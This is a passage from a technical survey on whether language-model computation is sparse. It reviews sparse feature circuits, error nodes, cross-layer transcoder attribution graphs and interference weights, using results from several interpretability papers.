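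A language model with known units would allow a direct check. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer model trained on children's stories, in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at a time. Its neurons are much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same loss, and the weights show exactly what each one reads and writes. The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with the correct number of latents and of active latents. The direction a neuron writes had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with its closest match in the transcoder and 0.465 with its closest match in the SAE. Perfect recovery would give 1, and random directions roughly 0.24.

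Even under these favourable conditions, the SAE's latents were far from the model's own units, and virtual weights computed from them would be unreliable. Korznikov and colleagues did not test dictionaries trained for sparse connections. Training such dictionaries on this model would show whether the penalty brings the latents closer to the real neurons and whether the surviving edges match the model's real connections. Some of those connections may well be dense, since having few active neurons does not guarantee few connections. A trustworthy method would have to leave the dense ones dense.

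## Sparse feature circuits for single tasks

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for circuits of SAE latents that can do a single task while the rest of the network is held fixed. They found that about 100 nodes account for most of a small language model's ability to match verbs to their subjects. This is good evidence that a narrow task needs few latents, but much weaker evidence that each latent has few connections, because the group ablated the latents but not the connections between them.

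### From paired prompts to a graph

The method requires pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric $m$ that depends on the difference, here the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Marks and colleagues place an SAE on the output of every attention and MLP sublayer and on the residual stream after every layer. The Jacobian between two dictionaries omits whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues keep this remainder in the graph as an error node, so that latents and error nodes together reproduce the model exactly. In the agreement tasks, the same latent at two positions in the sentence counts as two nodes.

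The importance of a node $a$ is its indirect effect, the change in the metric when the node takes the value it has on the other prompt:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \,\big|\, a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every node. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all nodes at once by multiplying the slope of $m$ with respect to $a$ by the change in $a$. The estimate fails where an effect saturates. Suppose $m$ equals $a$ until $a$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. If $a$ falls from 3 to 0, $m$ falls by 1, but the slope at $a = 3$ is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope at ten points between 3 and 0, which gives −1.2, much closer to the true change of −1. Marks and colleagues found attribution patching accurate for most nodes, but they used integrated gradients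 because attribution patching underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

They average each node's effect over all the pairs and keep the nodes above a threshold $T_N$. An edge from $u$ to $d$ gets a similar score, with all nodes between the two held constant:

$$\mathrm{IE}(u \to d) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

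The middle factor is an entry of the Jacobian. The other two weight it by how much $d$ matters to the task and how much $u$ differs between the prompts. An edge stays in the graph if its score exceeds a second threshold $T_E$, usually a tenth of $T_N$.

### Agreement across a relative clause

In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb must agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer. Marks and colleagues studied this task in Pythia-70M and chose a threshold that left 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand.

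At the subject, latents in the embeddings and early layers detect whether the noun is singular or plural. Other latents detect the start of the relative clause. At the last word of the clause, attention carries over whether the subject is singular or plural, and latents in the final layers raise the probability of one verb form relative to the other. There is also a simpler route, in which the latents that detect singular or plural nouns promote matching verb forms in general.

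The circuit in the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B has 223 nodes and a similar structure. It also contains latents that track the grammatical number of a whole noun phrase. One, in layer 12, is active throughout a plural noun phrase but not on a singular phrase inside it.

In both models, the circuit for sentences with subjects like "The secretaries near the cars" shares over 85% of its features with the circuit for relative clauses. These features therefore seem to represent something about grammar rather than one sentence template. But the two labelled circuits for relative clauses each preserve only 21% of the model's performance, so most of that performance depends on components the researchers didn't explain.

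### How many nodes the task needs

To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to that node's average value at the same position in the sentence. Faithfulness is the share of the metric that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node at its average. If the metric is 4 for $M$, 0 for $\varnothing$ and 3 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.75. Completeness applies the same formula to the model with the circuit removed, so the ideal score is 0. The table gives the results for four kinds of sentence, on examples not used to find the circuits.

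| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in a latent circuit that preserves most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons needed to preserve half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Latent-circuit nodes whose removal destroys the performance | a few | a few |
| Neurons whose removal has the same effect | hundreds | thousands |

A circuit of a hundred nodes is small even compared with the number of active latents. Summed across all the SAEs on Pythia-70M, an average of about 1,860 latents are active per token of ordinary text, or roughly 11,000 for a six-word prompt. The circuit keeps about 1% of these, so activation sparsity alone does not explain its size.

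Another experiment in the same paper supports the claim that the nodes have real effects. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They found a circuit of 67 latents in Pythia-70M and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Switching off those 55 lowered the classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 87.4% to 54.0% and raised its accuracy at predicting profession from 61.9% to 88.5%. Switching off random latents had almost no effect.

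The comparison with neurons was less fair than it looks, because the "neurons" in the table are coordinates of the residual stream and of the sublayers' outputs. Those coordinates are fairly arbitrary, since a matrix multiplication has already mixed the MLP's hidden units together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B with the hidden units themselves. The circuit needed about a hundredth as many hidden units as MLP outputs. The remaining gap to SAE latents closed with a different attribution method, RelP, which treats attention patterns, normalisation scales and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constants when computing gradients. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

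The 200 neurons are not directly comparable with the 100 nodes in Pythia-70M, because the models differ and the neuron test ablates only MLP neurons. But the result suggests that the large gap in the table came mostly from the choice of coordinates and attribution method. It also strengthens the case for small task circuits, because using hidden neurons requires no dictionary and leaves no reconstruction error.

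SAE latents kept a clear lead over neurons in image models. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, built circuits from the residual streams of three such models, and averaged faithfulness over many circuit sizes:

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected latents | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
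| Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |

The neurons here are probably also coordinates of the residual stream, in which case this comparison has the same weakness as the one by Marks and colleagues.

### What an error node can hide

An error node counts as one node, but in Pythia-70M it holds 512 numbers. Suppose 300 directions each contribute 0.01 to a later latent, and the SAE's reconstruction omits all of them. The error node then carries their combined contribution of 3, and the graph shows one strong edge in place of 300 weak ones.

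Error nodes could carry a dense computation from layer to layer through the whole model while adding few nodes to the circuit. Pythia-70M has 19 SAEs, so a six-token prompt has only 114 error nodes, and these contain everything the SAEs missed.

Marks and colleagues tested how much the circuits rely on the error nodes. Removing all of them severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness any circuit could reach. Removing only those of the attention and MLP sublayers did less harm, so the errors in the residual stream matter most.

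The quality of the SAEs helps explain this. The table shows the results of replacing activations in Pythia-70M with one SAE's reconstruction at a time.

| Location | Variance the SAE explains | Rise in the model's loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP outputs | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream after each layer | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |

The SAEs explain similar shares of variance in attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but their errors raise the loss far more in the residual stream. An attention or MLP output is one addition to the stream, whereas the stream after a layer contains everything that earlier layers pass on. Even the smallest increase in loss from residual stream errors is more than twice the 0.1 that Bushnaq and colleagues allowed in their edge ablations.

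Better dictionaries should reduce the problem. In the 2024 preprint, Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits from better SAEs. A fair description of a circuit's size would include both the number of latents and the share of the effect that passes through error nodes.

### Few nodes but possibly many edges

Marks and colleagues compute their faithfulness scores by ablating nodes. During the test, the model's own weights still connect all the remaining nodes, including pairs whose edge falls below the edge threshold $T_E$, so this threshold determines only which edges appear in the drawing.

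The Pythia-70M circuit for relative clauses uses a node threshold $T_N$ of 0.1 and an edge threshold $T_E$ of 0.01. Suppose a latent affects the metric by 0.18 in total, through 20 later latents that each transmit 0.009. The latent would stay in the circuit, but the drawing would show no edges leaving it, even though all 20 connections contribute to the faithfulness score. A circuit of 86 nodes can have up to 3,655 edges, and the faithfulness test does not show whether the circuit needs 100 of them or 3,000.

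Some of the edges probably only copy information from one layer's latents to the next, which is the problem Staircase SAEs were meant to solve. Latents for the noun's grammatical number appear in the embeddings and in layers 0 to 4 of Pythia-70M, and in layers 0 to 22 of Gemma-2-2B.

Arora and colleagues come closer to testing edges. They took the 1,000 most important neurons, scored the edges between them and kept the strongest. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%. That is about 20% of the roughly 500,000 possible edges between 1,000 neurons, although the paper gives 10%. If all 1,000 neurons remain, each has about 100 incoming edges on average, which is within the range of 38 to 154 inputs per feature estimated for GPT2-small with LIB.

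The number of edges needed could be higher or lower than 100,000. The test, as the paper describes it, sets a neuron to its average once the neuron has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, and the paper defines no intervention on a single edge. Weak edges between surviving neurons may therefore have stayed active, in which case 100,000 is too low. But about 200 neurons were enough in the test with paired prompts, and 200 neurons have at most 19,900 edges between them. So 100,000 may instead be too high because the edges were ranked poorly.

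Kim and colleagues measured how strongly the selected latents influence one another. They replaced those in one layer with their median values and recorded how far the activations of selected latents in later layers fell. The average drop was about 54% in all three models, compared with 31 to 36% for randomly chosen latents. The selected latents are clearly connected, but almost half of the activation in later layers remained. Some of that remainder comes from the medians, which need not be zero, and the rest probably comes from latents outside the circuit.

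Studies of larger components have also found a dense tail. According to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), faithfulness rises quickly as a circuit grows but reaches 1 only once the circuit includes many less important edges.

### Why a narrow task keeps the circuit small

The paired prompts hold most of the computation constant. Both prompts in a pair call for a verb, and they have the same structure and nearly the same words. A latent that represents any of these shared facts has the same value on both prompts, so its indirect effect is zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. The metric compares only two forms of one verb, so it leaves out still more of the computation.

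The ablation has the same bias. Suppose a latent adds up 1,000 inputs of similar strength, and only five differ between singular and plural sentences. Setting the other 995 to their averages hardly changes anything, because they were already near those values. A circuit with five inputs therefore gets a faithfulness of about 1, although the latent depends on 1,000. Another task might vary a different five, and across 200 such tasks every input could be important in one. Setting the nodes outside the circuit to zero would be a stricter test, although it can push the model into states that never occur in normal use.

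Averaging over prompts can hide inputs even within one task. A general "plural noun" latent must respond to "teachers", "managers", "cars" and thousands of other words, and many of these words have their own latents in the early layers. On any one prompt, the general latent may depend on only one of these inputs. If a word's latent has an effect of 1 on 3 prompts out of 300 and no effect on the others, its average effect is 0.01, and a node threshold of 0.1 removes it. The finished circuit may therefore omit thousands of inputs that each matter on only a few prompts.

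The faithfulness scores leave out the first third of each circuit. Marks and colleagues excluded it because early latents respond to specific words, and the test sentences contain different words from those used to find the circuit. This was a reasonable way to test the later layers, but it omits connections from many words to one general feature, which are among the most likely to be dense over all inputs.

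The circuits can still be correct explanations of agreement, since ignoring everything the two prompts share helps a person see why the model chose "do" over "does". Testing interaction sparsity, though, would require following one latent through many tasks and counting all the inputs that ever mattered to it. Marks and colleagues have some material for this because they also generated circuits automatically for thousands of behaviours of Pythia-70M, such as continuing a numbered list. They found that some behaviours that looked like a single mechanism combined several. For example, the model predicts "to" in one way after words like "asked" and in another after the object of a verb, as in "direct the user to". They did not measure how faithful these automatic circuits are.

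### Several circuits for one task

If a task had exactly one small circuit, that circuit would be a good candidate for the mechanism the model uses. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits for the same task in GPT-2. Their nodes are attention heads and whole MLPs, so the results apply only indirectly to SAE latents. The main task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John left, John gave the keys to" with the right name. To find a circuit, they learned which edges to keep and set all others to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the previous circuit.

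Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, chose the right name every time but shared only 96 edges. The model has about 32,500 edges, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Twenty circuits found from different random starting points had 20 edges in common, and 20 found with the penalty had 11. The group also found a three-edge circuit that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of its edges from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

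Chen and colleagues explain this by proposing that the answer is a sum of many small contributions, so many different subsets add up to nearly the same result. Suppose 1,000 edges each add 0.1 to the score of the right name, and the model outputs that name when the total exceeds 10. Any 101 edges are enough, so nine circuits that share no edges would all pass the test. A small circuit can therefore give the right answer even when the model's computation is very dense.

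This objection is weaker against the agreement circuits, because their faithfulness score measures how strongly the model prefers one verb form, not just whether it gets the answer right. In the example, 101 edges supply only a tenth of the total, so they would score about 0.1. If the nodes contributed this evenly, preserving half of the performance would take half of them, but 100 nodes out of roughly 11,000 active latents preserved most of it. Removing a few of the nodes also destroyed the performance, which would not happen if dozens of other circuits could perform the same task.

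Chen and colleagues' belief that all the circuits in GPT-2 work in the intact model is also open to some doubt. Removing the first of their two circuits leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy drops to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. The second circuit may work on its own partly because the rest of the model is switched off. With a different search method, the group also compared circuits that only had to favour the right name with circuits that had to match the model's full predictions. The least similar pair had an overlap of 6% under the looser requirement and 34% under the stricter one. So part of the variety comes from the looser requirement, but even under the stricter one the circuits are far from unique.

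The circuit found for a task also depends on the attribution method and the examples used. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares two attribution methods on the same tasks and reports an average overlap between their circuits of 0.23 for whole components and 0.16 for neurons (the number of shared units divided by the number in either circuit). Circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. For a single task, neuron circuits found on different inputs consisted mostly of different neurons. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for two variants of a task were faithful on each other's examples in only 43 of 136 pairs.

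Agreement may have smaller and more stable circuits than most other tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which Gemma 2B used very similar circuits for agreement in English and Spanish, both relying on one direction for the number of the subject. This fits the large overlap between the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases.

The size of an agreement circuit seems fairly stable across dictionaries. In Gemma-2-2B, Arora and colleagues found circuits of similar size with SAEs of 16,000 and 65,000 latents. But a stable explanation would require equivalent features in both circuits, which they did not test.

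Kim and colleagues' random circuits are random selections of nodes from a trained network, so they show that the selection method works, but not that training made the circuits small. Testing this would require repeating the analysis on a model with re-initialised weights and counting the nodes needed to reproduce the slight change in its preference between "is" and "are" when "teacher" becomes "teachers". If about 1% of active latents were again enough, the small circuits would result from the paired prompts and the dictionary, not from anything the model had learned.

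## Attribution graphs for single prompts

A circuit for a task is an average over many prompts, so it can omit inputs that matter on only a few of them. Attribution graphs avoid this by explaining one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, March 2025) introduced them, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. On a single prompt, a few hundred features often account for most of the influence the method can trace. Across all prompts, the same features have very many weak connections, and it is unclear how many of these the model needs.

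In one of the clearest cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku is prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. Lindsey and colleagues tested the path through Texas in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features instead. The model then answered "Sacramento".

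### A transcoder that writes to every later layer

The graphs depend on a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which replaces all of the model's MLPs at once. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

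Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ contains the latent activations, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the CLT's estimate of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error in the MLP outputs plus a penalty on active latents. The CLT has no penalty on connections, unlike the masked transcoders for Pythia-70m.

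CLT features can write to multiple later layers, which shortens the graph. Models often preserve information by amplifying it again at each layer, and per-layer transcoders represent each amplification with a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. In one comparison, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

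Some of this simplicity comes from the method, not the model. In the per-layer graph for the same prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and they then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph does not show this exchange, so it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model works that way.

Anthropic trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model averaged 88 active latents per token with a reconstruction error of 11.5%, and the largest for Haiku averaged 235 with an error of 21.7%.

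When the researchers ran the 18-layer model with the largest CLT in place of its MLPs, its most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher. Errors compound in this test because each layer's latents are computed from activations that earlier errors have altered. The match rate rose as the dictionary grew, and it was higher for the CLT than for per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents.

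### Linear edges on one prompt

A replacement that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which differs from the general one in two ways:

1. It reuses the attention patterns and the layer-norm denominators that the original model computed on that prompt, and treats them as constants.
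2. At every layer and token, it adds the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's estimate. This difference becomes an error node, which sends influence to later nodes but receives none.

The local model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly, because the error nodes supply whatever the CLT fails to reconstruct. The match would be exact even with a bad CLT, so it is no evidence that the two models work the same way.

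Freezing these parts leaves the latents' own activation functions as the only nonlinear steps. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}\big)^{T} J_{\ell \to t}\; \mathbf{e}_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ describes how a signal travels from one layer and position to the other, either along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. If the source has activation 4 and the sum is 0.5, the edge is 2.

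The edges into a latent add up exactly to its input before the activation function. The MLP's nonlinearity is inside the latents here, so a signal that stays at one position has the same weight on every prompt, and only the part that passes through attention varies. In the SAE experiments, the derivative between two latents could change whenever an MLP neuron switched on or off.

Besides latents and error nodes, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens and for the possible outputs.

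### Pruning by influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To choose which to keep, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $\hat{A}$ is the resulting matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source, the total influence over paths of every length is

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

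Suppose an output receives +7 from feature A, −2 from feature B and +1 from feature C. After rescaling, their shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose also that A gets 90% of its input from the prompt's only token and 10% from an error node, B gets half from each, and C depends on the token alone. The token's influence on the output is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.83. Sorting the nodes by influence gives:

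| Node | Influence on the output | Cumulative share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.83 | 41.5% |
| Feature A | 0.70 | 76.5% |
| Feature B | 0.20 | 86.5% |
| Error node | 0.17 | 95% |
| Feature C | 0.10 | 100% |

With the default threshold of 80%, pruning leaves only the token and feature A. The route through them carries 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the path weight, whereas all routes from the token to the output carried 83% before pruning. The remaining edge into the output is 7, although the true sum is 6, because pruning removed a feature that lowered the output. Keeping most of the influence therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining edges add up to the right value.

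A second step prunes the edges between the surviving nodes. It multiplies each edge's rescaled weight by the influence of its target node and keeps the edges with the largest products until they account for 98% of the total.

Together, the two pruning steps typically reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Removing nodes accounts for about a 100-fold reduction in edges, because a tenth of the nodes form only about a hundredth of the possible pairs. The second step cuts the remaining edges about fivefold, so roughly a fifth of the edges among the nodes that matter on a prompt carry 98% of the scored influence. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

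This is fairly sparse, but each node can still have many inputs. In a pruned graph of 500 nodes, a fifth of the roughly 125,000 possible pairs would be 25,000 edges, or an average of 50 inputs per node. The LIB experiment implied a similar range for GPT2-small, 38 to 154 inputs per feature, although the figure of 50 is for a single prompt. Researchers make the graphs readable by grouping similar latents by hand and drawing only some of the groups.

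*Circuit Tracing* uses one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, to show how the results depend on the threshold. Completeness measures how much of each node's input comes from other nodes still in the graph.

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises completeness by 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.04. The first few dozen nodes matter most, and the many nodes after them each contribute a little.

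### How much passes through error nodes

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions of two scores that measure how far a graph explains an output through features. The replacement score is the share of path weight reaching the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. A score of 0.6 means that 40% of the weight starts at error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output.

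Completeness is usually much higher because it counts only each node's direct inputs. If every node in a five-step chain gets 90% of its input from features, completeness is about 0.9, but the share of weight that avoids error nodes along the whole chain is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

This helps explain the advantage of CLTs. On an example prompt about telephone interviews, the CLT and the per-layer transcoders had almost equal completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length from the earlier comparison gives 0.60 and 0.40. The CLT's higher replacement score therefore seems to come mainly from taking fewer steps, with each step only slightly more accurate.

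Several groups have repeated the analysis on open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a software library tested on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, and Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Model and replacement | Replacement score | Share from error nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 18-layer model, CLT, one prompt | 0.61 | 39% | 0.80 |
| The same, per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 63% | 0.78 |
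| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, CLT | about 0.8 | about 20% | about 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, best CLT, 100 prompts | 0.62 | 38% | 0.90 |

These scores show that error nodes carry a substantial share in every case. Because the scores come from different prompts and dictionaries, they are not evidence that smaller models are easier to explain. On some prompts, error nodes hide nearly all of the computation. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

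Anthropic reports that larger dictionaries improve both scores, but with diminishing returns. Zhuo and colleagues measured the same pattern for reconstruction error. Between 8,192 and 32,768 latents per layer, each doubling lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%. If the trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many latents.

Larger dictionaries also split features more finely. Anthropic's researchers collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The latents became more specialised as the CLT grew. A larger dictionary can therefore give a more complete graph for each prompt but make it harder to see that the model uses the same mechanism on several prompts.

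A high replacement score doesn't mean that the replacement behaves like the original. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic and four other organisations published their replications on the website Neuronpedia. They fine-tuned per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the model's predictions with the transcoders in place closer to the original's. The difference in predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20 nats, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore treats the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction and judges the replacement model as a whole by its predictions.

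Long prompts are harder to graph because doubling a prompt's length quadruples the number of pairs of latents. At 235 active latents per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 latents and up to 11 million pairs. For longer prompts, Anthropic's algorithm explores only the most influential nodes and counts the unexplored ones as errors. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits similar graphs to the 7,500 most influential latents.

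Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and they write that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This doesn't show that the other three-quarters involve denser computation, because the method also fails when error nodes hide the answer or when the interesting step is in attention.

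### Testing edges in the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. Testing a direct edge this way shows little because, with attention frozen, the change in the target follows almost automatically from the calculation that produced the edge. Tests of effects that pass through several features are more informative.

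In one test on 20 prompts, the researchers switched off every feature in turn and recorded how later features changed. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. In a broader test, they compared how the local replacement model and the original model responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew over further layers. Larger dictionaries matched the direction of the changes slightly less well and their size considerably less well, even though they reconstruct the activations better.

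Setting a feature to zero was often not enough to change the model's answer, so the researchers had to set it to a negative multiple of its usual value. They suspect the intervention captures only part of the mechanism. Other features may do the same job, or the signal may also run through error nodes or pruned connections.

### Where the dense tail comes from

Most of the possible connections between features never appear in a graph for one prompt, because most features are inactive. To describe how a model works on all inputs, one would have to read the virtual weights, which are the overlaps between what one latent writes and what another reads. For a CLT, the virtual weight between $s$ and $t$ is

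$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}\Big)^{T} \mathbf{e}_t$$

Multiplying the overlap between two features' directions by the source feature's activation gives the part of the edge that stays at one token position. The residual stream has a few thousand dimensions but millions of feature directions, so nearly all of these overlaps are nonzero. Many are interference weights, which are unwanted connections caused by superposition.

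Anthropic's researchers took 1,000 latents of the 18-layer model from graphs for addition problems and examined all their connections over about 150 million tokens. Most of the smallest weights, and a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, even beyond the 99.9999th percentile, joined latents that were never active together.

A toy model by Olah and colleagues suggests that this happens because training does not keep the weight between two features small if they never occur together. The model had two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative.

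However, the absence of joint activity is weak evidence about any one pair. With 88 of 10 million latents active per token, two latents that were active independently and equally often would be active together about once in 13 billion tokens, so only about one such pair in 86 would be active together in a sample of 150 million tokens. A connection that looks unused might matter on a rare kind of text. A strong negative weight may also prevent joint activity, because its function is to keep the later feature off.

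*Circuit Tracing* corrects for interference by weighting each connection by how active its source is when the target is active:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

A weight of 5 between latents that are never active together gets a score of 0, while a weight of 0.1 gets 0.8 if its source latent has an average activation of 8 when the target is active. For a latent that promotes the names of games, ranking connections by this score removed many unrelated ones from the top of the list. But the score is also high for many extremely small weights whose latents are often active together, and it does not capture inhibition. The researchers do not consider it a full solution.

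Restricting the inputs worked better. When the researchers looked only at latents active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition problems, most of the connections made sense. For example, latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted latents for sums ending in 5. These connections hold over a whole task, which a graph for one prompt cannot show. We still don't know how many connections the same latents have on other inputs, and the researchers found that the model also uses some of its addition features in quite different contexts.

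### Noise or discarded computation

The weak connections could be noise that remains in the model because removing it would use up capacity. If so, pruning reveals the sparse set of real connections. But the weak connections could also be many small contributions that matter together. Pruning would then discard part of the computation and make the graph look sparser than the model is.

Two latents being rarely active together supports the first reading only for weights considered across all inputs. It can't explain the weak edges that pruning removes from a single prompt's graph, because both latents are active on that prompt and the edge contributes to the later latent's input. These edges would be noise only if their contributions cancelled, stayed constant or had no effect on the output.

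Olah and colleagues trained a toy model twice, from different random starting points, to tell noise from computation. The weights needed for the task agreed between the two versions, while the interference weights were unrelated. Doing the same with language models would require first matching features between the two versions.

A more direct test would remove all the weak edges at once and run the model onward. Each target should receive the average of the input it lost, so that removing a constant contribution doesn't count as damage. The weak edges would be noise if the output probabilities held up on a wide range of prompts, including rare ones, but would contribute to the computation if the probabilities got worse. The replacement and completeness scores can't distinguish these cases, because they only add up absolute influence in the graph and don't involve running the model without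 the missing edges.

The closest existing measurement is in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Turner and colleagues ranked the 331 million direct weights of their one-layer transformer by effect on its predictions, and deleted them from the bottom up:

| Weights deleted | Rise in loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

With 99% deleted, which leaves about as many weights as the original model has parameters, performance was much worse.

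In Turner and colleagues' sample of 7,765 weights, about 48% lowered the loss on average, roughly an eighth had no effect, and the rest raised it. The total harm was about 8% of the total benefit. Since 13.6% of the weights supply 99% of the benefit, the other 86% contain all the harmful weights and only 1% of the benefit. If the weights' effects were additive, deleting that 86% would make the model slightly better.

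Most of the tail in this model therefore looks like noise, but removing the noise doesn't leave a sparse network. The helpful 13.6% comes to about 45 million weights, about 16 times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense in this basis, and they don't expect a better ranking of the weights to change that.

Their example of a latent that activates on line breaks shows why edges need to be tested together. Its largest positive direct weights come from the token's position in the text. Position also reaches the latent through attention, and the two contributions almost exactly cancel, leaving a roughly constant sum. Someone who read only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that position strongly affects the latent. Deleting only one contribution would disturb the latent, because the other would no longer be cancelled.

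Turner and colleagues also found that a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so a weight with an average effect near zero may still be useful. Even weights that are truly noise may matter outside the training data. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Such inputs could activate combinations of features that normally never occur. The group thinks safety research can probably ignore most of these weights, but says that this claim needs serious scrutiny.

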